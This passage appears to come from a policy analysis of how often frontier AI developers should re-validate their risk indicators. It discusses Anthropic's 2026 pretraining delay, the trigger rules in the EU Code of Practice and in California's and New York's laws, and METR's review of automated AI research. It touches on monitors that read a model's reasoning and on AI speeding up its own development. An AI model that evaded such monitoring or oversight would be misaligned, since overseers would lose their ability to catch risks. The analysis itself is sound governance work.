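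*L* is also unlikely to stay constant. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes METR's late-2026 estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR concluded that help from AI was much of the reason. In Kaio and Osaki's approximate solution, the number of inspections per unit of time rises with the square root of the failure rate. If doubling the pace of progress makes indicators go stale twice as fast, a six-month interval should shrink to 4.2 months. If it also doubles the harm from relying on a stale indicator, the interval should shrink to three months.

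*Maintenance Theory of Reliability* lists further assumptions: checks take no time, they don't affect the failure rate, and the operator replaces a failed unit immediately. None of these holds for a risk indicator. Each run of a test gives its questions another chance to leak into training data. Building a replacement can take months, during which the developer has no valid indicator. If the developer carries on as before for three months while building one, that adds 2 to the yearly loss in the six-month example, as much as the re-validations cost. It can avoid most of that loss by assuming, until the new indicator is ready, that the model has crossed the threshold, or by starting on the replacement before the old test fails.

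The model also assumes that the same party pays for the checks and suffers the losses. A developer pays all of *c*, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the developer bears a quarter of *d*, its best interval is a year instead of six months. If it bears 1%, it would save money by never re-validating, because each re-validation costs it 1 and restores a sound indicator for two years on average, which is worth only 0.32 to it. Reputation, liability and its staff's principles may raise the developer's share, but its choice of interval is weak evidence that the interval is right for everyone else.

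Joint funding, as in the novice trial, would help with part of this problem by reducing each company's *c*. A finding that benchmarks overstate what novices can do is useful to every developer, whoever paid for the trial, so each has an incentive to let the others pay.

### Cheaper screening and slower releases

A developer can also change the inputs, for example by using screening tests to reduce the cost of checking. Suppose a monthly screening test costs a fiftieth as much as a full re-validation and detects 60% of the ways an indicator can become stale, but never the rest. The developer could then extend the interval between full re-validations from 6 months to 9.5, and the total yearly cost would fall from 4 to about 3.3, even with a full re-validation after every alarm. If the test actually detects only 30%, the total yearly cost at the 9.5-month interval is back at 4. The developer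 should therefore not extend the interval until it has evidence of what its screening test can detect.

Limited release reduces *d*. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers add precautionary safeguards and finish their detailed assessments while only a restricted group can use the model. If these precautions cut the possible harm to a quarter, the developer can wait twice as long between checks of the same model. The benefit is much smaller for dangers that arise inside the company, where the model may already have wide access.

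Slowing AI development reduces *L*, because with fewer changes a year, an indicator has fewer chances to become stale. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing development enough to proceed safely, but rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He adds that no incident prompted the delay.

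Some coverage conflated the pretraining delay with a separate decision about releases. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has also put off the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. Smaller-scale research continues during the pretraining delay, and Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing that the setbacks in launching models have led to "costly delays".

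The main drawback of re-validation is lost ground against competitors. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could be half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes a warning in Anthropic's October share filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". When re-validation holds up a release, *c* is therefore much higher than the staff and laboratory bills alone. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

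A single delay probably lowers *L* only slightly. Suppose a company trains a new generation every four months and each generation is equally likely to make an indicator stale. Adding six weeks to every cycle would lower *L* by about a quarter and lengthen the best re-validation interval from six months to seven. A one-time delay of six weeks only postpones the next generation. New post-training methods, better scaffolds and wider internal use can also make an indicator stale while pretraining is delayed, and Anthropic has not announced a delay to those.

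A delay helps more by leaving time for a check before the next model arrives. Six weeks is enough to test for particular bottlenecks, which the Forum estimates takes a couple of weeks at most, but not for the eight weeks of laboratory work in the novice trial. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable, which would be just long enough for a bottleneck test. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable. That would leave time for the laboratory phase of a novice trial, but the analysis would have to be much faster than in 2025.

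Neither the delay nor the waiting period requires re-validation. Anthropic could spend all six weeks on security and alignment, as it says it mainly intends to, and start pretraining in January with the same indicators and thresholds. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and can't tell when pretraining starts, so they must rely on Anthropic's word for how long the delay lasts. Outsiders could judge the delay more easily if it ended with a published re-validation, because they could read what the reviewers checked and found.

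## Combining triggers and deciding who may call them

A developer can combine triggers so that a check is due as soon as any one fires. A gap in one trigger then matters less, because another may cover it. But someone still has to decide whether a change is big enough to require a check, and that person usually works for the company that would have to pay for it and wait for the result.

### What the EU Code requires

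The most complete combined rule is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code and use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models on the European market. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

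Signatories to the Code must run screening tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points and must justify them in its safety framework. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute used to run the model, or affordances (what the model's environment lets it do, such as which tools it can use). The screening tests don't have to meet the Code's standards of rigour, so they are only re-measurement. If the test results, incidents or post-launch monitoring are worrying, the company must look more closely, which can mean a full assessment.

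In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, develops scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. The Code requires the tests to have external validity, meaning that their results represent the model's behaviour outside the test. A full assessment therefore includes re-validation. The company must also leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been, so it needs some record of its earlier mistakes.

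A full assessment is due before a model goes on the market. It is due again, along with an updated report to the EU's AI Office, whenever the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the company named in advance has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more compute at run time.
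- People use the model in a materially different way, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments undermine the external validity of the tests, greatly improve on the testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is inaccurate.

The last of these is a direct trigger for re-validation, because it can fire when neither the model nor its score has changed.

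The first is unusual because the company writes the trigger itself. In every report, it must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. For example, a company that relies on reading a model's reasoning could write that its case fails if monitors catch fewer than 90% of planted violations. The people who know the model best would then be setting a precise rule before they had any reason to avoid a check. But they could also write conditions too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met.

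A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before offering the new version on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. It isn't clear that a company must wait for the result before giving its own internal agents wider access.

As a backstop, companies must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most kinds of test, so testers have to start by about the fifth month. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. The exception for unchanged models weakens the backstop where it is most useful, because a new route to harm can make an indicator out of date even when the model has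 not changed.

The Code also makes an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains, and the company must not know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. A much more capable model could pass this comparison if the benchmark is saturated. But the Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin for measurement error, so a careful company would not rely on a saturated one.

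Under the Code, companies don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", which saves a lot of pointless work. But deciding that an old test is still appropriate is itself re-validation, and the Code sets no minimum for how thorough that decision must be.

At least every 12 months, a company must also assess whether its whole framework suits the risks its models pose now and over the next year. This is the natural time to check whether the danger thresholds are set at the right level.

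### What California and New York require

The two American state laws are mostly about publication. California's SB 53 (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one.

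New York's RAISE Act sets the same deadlines in nearly the same words (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Neither law explicitly requires a developer to repeat a test or to check whether the test still measures the danger. The yearly review could include re-validation, since the framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds. But a developer that reread its framework and changed nothing would seem to comply.

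Both laws also require a summary every three months of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that has made no new assessment has nothing to summarise. Under California's law, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing, but under New York's, a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the change.

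| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, screening tests | At trigger points the company chooses | Re-measurement |
| EU Code, full assessment | Before a model goes on the market, and when something materially undermines the case for it | Both, except for parts that are still appropriate |
| EU Code, updated model report | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Both, except for parts that are still appropriate |
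| EU Code, framework assessment | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for doubt | Re-validation of the overall approach, but no new tests |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, framework review | Every year | Neither explicitly, though a review may include re-validation |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, launch report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Publication of assessments made under the company's framework |
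| SB 53 and RAISE Act, internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Reporting only |

The state laws may have more effect indirectly, because they make a developer's own framework binding. A developer that promises to re-validate its indicators every June is legally required to do so, but it has hardly any duty if it only promises to do so "as appropriate". The laws therefore make precise triggers more valuable to the public and riskier for the company that writes them.

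### One year under eight rules

A hypothetical year shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A developer has a valid indicator at month 0. At month 2, it adopts a new training method that makes the indicator stale. At month 4, it gives its agents new access, which breaks another assumption behind the score. At month 6, it finishes a model with five times the effective compute, but this does not make the indicator less valid. At month 8, the test saturates.

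Suppose every check is instant and repairs all faults present. Drift monitoring raises an alarm one month after a fault begins, but never detects the change in access. The table counts the months, up to month 12, in which the indicator is stale.

| Rule | Checks | Stale months |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute has grown 4x | 1 | 8 |
| Every six months | 2 | 8 |
| Every three months | 4 | 4 |
| New training method only | 1 | 8 |
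| Change in deployment only | 1 | 6 |
| Drift alarm only | 2 | 6 |
| Method, deployment and drift, with a six-month backstop | 3 | 1 |
| The same, but nobody reports the method change | 3 | 2 |

The method trigger prompts a check at month 2, which prevents any staleness from the new method. It does not respond to the new access, so the indicator is stale from month 4 to the end of the year. Drift monitoring finds the first fault at month 3 but misses the second, which lasts until the saturation alarm at month 9 prompts another check.

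The combined rule leads to checks at months 2, 4 and 9. It works better than quarterly checks, with one fewer check, because the checks happen in response to events. The main advantage of combining triggers is that one can catch what another misses. If nobody reports the method change, the drift alarm catches it at month 3 and the developer loses only one more month. Under a rule that relied on staff to report new methods, the developer would have lost far more time from the same mistake.

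The backstop never triggers in either version, but it would if the drift alarm were slower. A control chart with quarterly data can take a year or more to detect a shift. The backstop would then find the saturation at month 10, leaving two stale months instead of one. It would also help if staff failed to report the new access. Drift monitoring can't detect that fault, so the backstop would be the first rule to catch it, at month 8.

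The assumptions favour the combined rule. Every fault in this year has a matching trigger, and the developer makes no harmless changes to its methods or deployment. A real company makes many such changes, and each could trigger an unnecessary check. Assuming instant checks also makes every rule look better, especially the quarterly one, since real assessments take weeks.

This example understates the value of the compute trigger, because larger models often saturate tests. If the larger model here had done so when it arrived at month 6, the compute rule would have had four stale months instead of eight, with a single check.

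The most important assumption is that every check is a re-validation. If the developer only reran the test at each check, the indicator would stay stale from month 2 to month 12 under all eight rules.

Under the EU Code, the number of stale months would depend on how the company reads the word "materially". A company that read it strictly would treat the new method and the new access as material changes and do a full assessment for each. It would also notice that saturation had undermined its test, and would assess the larger model before selling it, leaving about one stale month. A company that judged both changes immaterial and overlooked the saturation would have only the launch at month 6 and the six-monthly updates as triggers, leaving eight stale months.

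### Why developers find that nothing notable has changed

Company policies now use similar words, such as "significantly" and "material", where some used to give numbers. Even people who apply these words honestly can be biased, because the burden of a check is immediate and visible, while the harm from skipping one is uncertain and falls mostly on others.

This example again uses the cost of one re-validation as its unit. Suppose a year of unnoticed staleness does 16 units of harm, a change has a 20% chance of having made an indicator stale, and the next scheduled check is six months away. The expected harm from skipping a check now is 0.2 × 16 × 0.5 = 1.6 units, so the check is worth its cost of 1. But if the company bears only a quarter of the harm, its own expected loss is 0.4, and it will prefer to wait. Its staff can put off the check without lying, by concluding that an ambiguous change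 isn't material, as their employer would prefer.

People who raise a concern face a similar imbalance. If an evaluator calls for a check that finds nothing, everyone can see that the launch was late for no reason, but probably nobody will ever know if the evaluator keeps quiet and the indicator is stale.

Outsiders can do little to enforce a re-validation trigger unless it refers to something they can observe, such as a publication date or the amount of compute used. To check for a new training method or wider internal access, they need the company's logs. Even with the logs, they can't prove that a company lacked "reasonable grounds to believe" something.

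Public models can also mislead about how fast a company is progressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Results from internal models rule that out. A regulator that looked only at released products could have accepted in good faith a finding of no material change.

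### The reply that fixed rules date quickly

Developers can answer that a fixed rule soon measures the wrong thing, and there is good evidence for this. In October 2025, the leaders of an international report on AI safety published an early update because a yearly report had become too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl add in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that most of the recent gains had come without larger training runs. A trigger based on pretraining compute would therefore have missed much of that year's progress, and a twelve-month schedule would have been late.

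The AI Act has the same problem. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Only a handful of models had crossed that threshold when the law passed, but the experts who drafted the Code warned that hundreds might do so within a few years. They recommended reviewing the Code itself regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Two years is a long time in this field, though they also wanted the AI Office to keep issuing guidance between reviews.

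The reply is convincing about numbers such as 4x or 10^25, but much weaker against rules about dates and procedure. Requirements to finish an assessment before launch, or to record why a change was not material, don't become outdated when someone invents a new training method. A six-month limit can become too long if progress speeds up, but it is still better than no limit.

A developer can also combine fixed rules with judgement, provided that staff can bring a check forward for any good reason but nobody can postpone one that a fixed rule has made due. The fixed rules would then set a minimum that remains useful even as they age. The Code doesn't go this far, because a company can skip the six-monthly update if it judges that its model is unchanged or similarly safe.

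A trigger can also be worded so that a company can't gain time by putting off a decision. A slow determination by Anthropic delays its deadline for analysing an internal model. Under the RAISE Act, however, the 72-hour deadline for critical safety incidents runs from either the developer's own determination or the moment it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The same wording would suit a trigger for re-validation, although people could still argue about which facts are sufficient.

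### Who can call a check today

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has had the clearest power to call for a check, and could demand a full assessment under version 2.2 of the company's policy. The officer still approves relevant deployment decisions and can presumably withhold approval until someone has done a check. This power is useful because the officer sees internal models early, but the officer is an employee, and using it means refusing colleagues who want to launch.

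The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing Anthropic's board, is further from these pressures. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 report and thinks it should at least do so next time. Such a review examines an existing assessment, so the trust would be more useful as a check on stale indicators if it could also request a new assessment between reports and had its own staff to tell it when one was needed.

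Regulators have strong powers, but none designed for this purpose. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. With access to a model, it could run its own tests, but it would first have to suspect that something was wrong. The Code's drafters warned in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and recommended a dedicated unit to do it. Without one, the AI Office would probably learn from the company using an indicator that it was stale.

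California and New York can penalise a developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework, but the text of neither state's law includes a power to order a new assessment.

Independent evaluators can't order a re-validation either, but in some cases they can do it themselves. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to each of their most capable released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. Because these evaluators don't have to wait for a trigger, they are a good protection against a company that finds no reason to check, but they can examine only models already on the market.

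Anthropic has gone further through arrangements with independent evaluators. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

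This could solve much of the verification problem, because people inside the company can see a new training method or a wider deployment when it happens. But the company under review grants this access voluntarily. Six people also can't follow every change at a company that large, so they have to choose what to look at.

### METR's autumn review

METR's work this autumn shows how much outside reviewers can find and how late they may find it. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic maintained that its models had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's work enough to produce two years of progress in one. It invited METR to examine this claim.

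After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed within a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement behind this estimate. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

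The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and that its best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how one combines these figures. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed in a twofold acceleration, AI alone would give about 1.8x, just short of the threshold. In a threefold acceleration, it would give 2.6x, well past it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed".

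METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is more cautious because it concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But a warning works only if the developer acts on it, and Anthropic had reported that there was nothing yet to act on.

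This does not by itself show that Anthropic's judgement was biased. The evidence falls on both sides of the threshold, and METR had data up to October that nobody had in August. Still, Anthropic resolved the uncertainty in the way that was least demanding for the company. Rodriguez explains that by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. When the data can't settle whether a model has passed a threshold, a precautionary rule would treat it as if it has, as version 2.2 of the policy did.

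The investigation also tested staff estimates of their own productivity as a possible indicator. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, up from half that with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. Staff estimates may show that models are becoming more useful, but METR re-validated them against a separate measure and found that a threshold based on them would have been badly misplaced.

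METR published its review 113 days after the report's coverage date. Two more internal models had finished training by then, one in August or September and one in September or October. A review this late can correct the record and improve the next report, but it can't prevent anyone from relying on an outdated indicator in the meantime.

Readers also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR was free to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know where evidence is missing but can't weigh it. The investigation must have begun by 20 August, well before the October announcement, and it isn't clear whether the newer publication terms would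 have allowed the same redactions.

Outside reviewers have had some influence without formal power. After criticising the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed. That is a good result for a reviewer who could only write an opinion, but it depended on Anthropic wanting METR's approval. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive outside review (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

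### What may continue while a check is overdue

A trigger has little effect if nothing happens when a developer ignores it. Most published rules specify when a check is due but not what the developer must stop doing if it is late.

The Code is strictest about deliberate changes to models on the market, since a company can't put the changed version on the market until it has finished the assessment. When other checks are overdue, the Code allows much of the company's activity to continue. A company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but the Code sets no expiry date for that determination. Read literally, it lets a company rely on last year's determination while this year's assessment is overdue.

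The Code also explicitly allows some delays. To avoid holding up a launch, a company acting in good faith can deliver its report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. This is harmless if the company has finished the assessment and only the paperwork is late. If a company has treated a model as similarly safe to an earlier one, and the earlier one loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it had skipped. During that time the model can apparently stay on sale even though its safety case has lost its main support, unless the company has other grounds for thinking the risks unacceptable.

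The American states impose financial penalties. An analysis by the California Legislature gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The RAISE Act counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so the smallest such company averages more than $1 million in revenue a day. New York's listed violations don't clearly include a missed yearly review, unless the developer promised the review in its own framework.

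New York does stop a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state in one case, when it lacks a current disclosure statement. The developer has to renew this statement at least every two years. It lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A developer could therefore lose the right to run its model because an address is out of date, even though an out-of-date risk indicator has no such effect. The legislature could extend the rule to require a current assessment as well.

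Automatic withdrawal would be too severe for most late checks. Taking a widely used model offline would disrupt many people who did not cause the delay, and a regulator with no other sanction would probably never use it. A better default is to block changes that would increase the risk. While a check is overdue, existing users could keep the model, but the developer could not widen access to it, release a more capable version or use it to train a successor. The developer would also have to apply the safeguards required for a model that had crossed the threshold. These restrictions would give the developer a reason to finish the check quickly and prevent new decisions from being based on a stale indicator.

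When the trigger is a serious incident, or the model may already be causing harm inside the company, a freeze is not enough, and the company should also reduce access to the model until the check is complete. The Code has suitable remedies, requiring a company that can't find the risks acceptable to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. But these apply only once the company has reached that finding or can foresee reaching it soon, so an overdue check delays them. A rule could treat the determination that the risks are acceptable as expired once a check is more than, say, 30 days late. The burden would then be on the company to show that its model is still acceptable.
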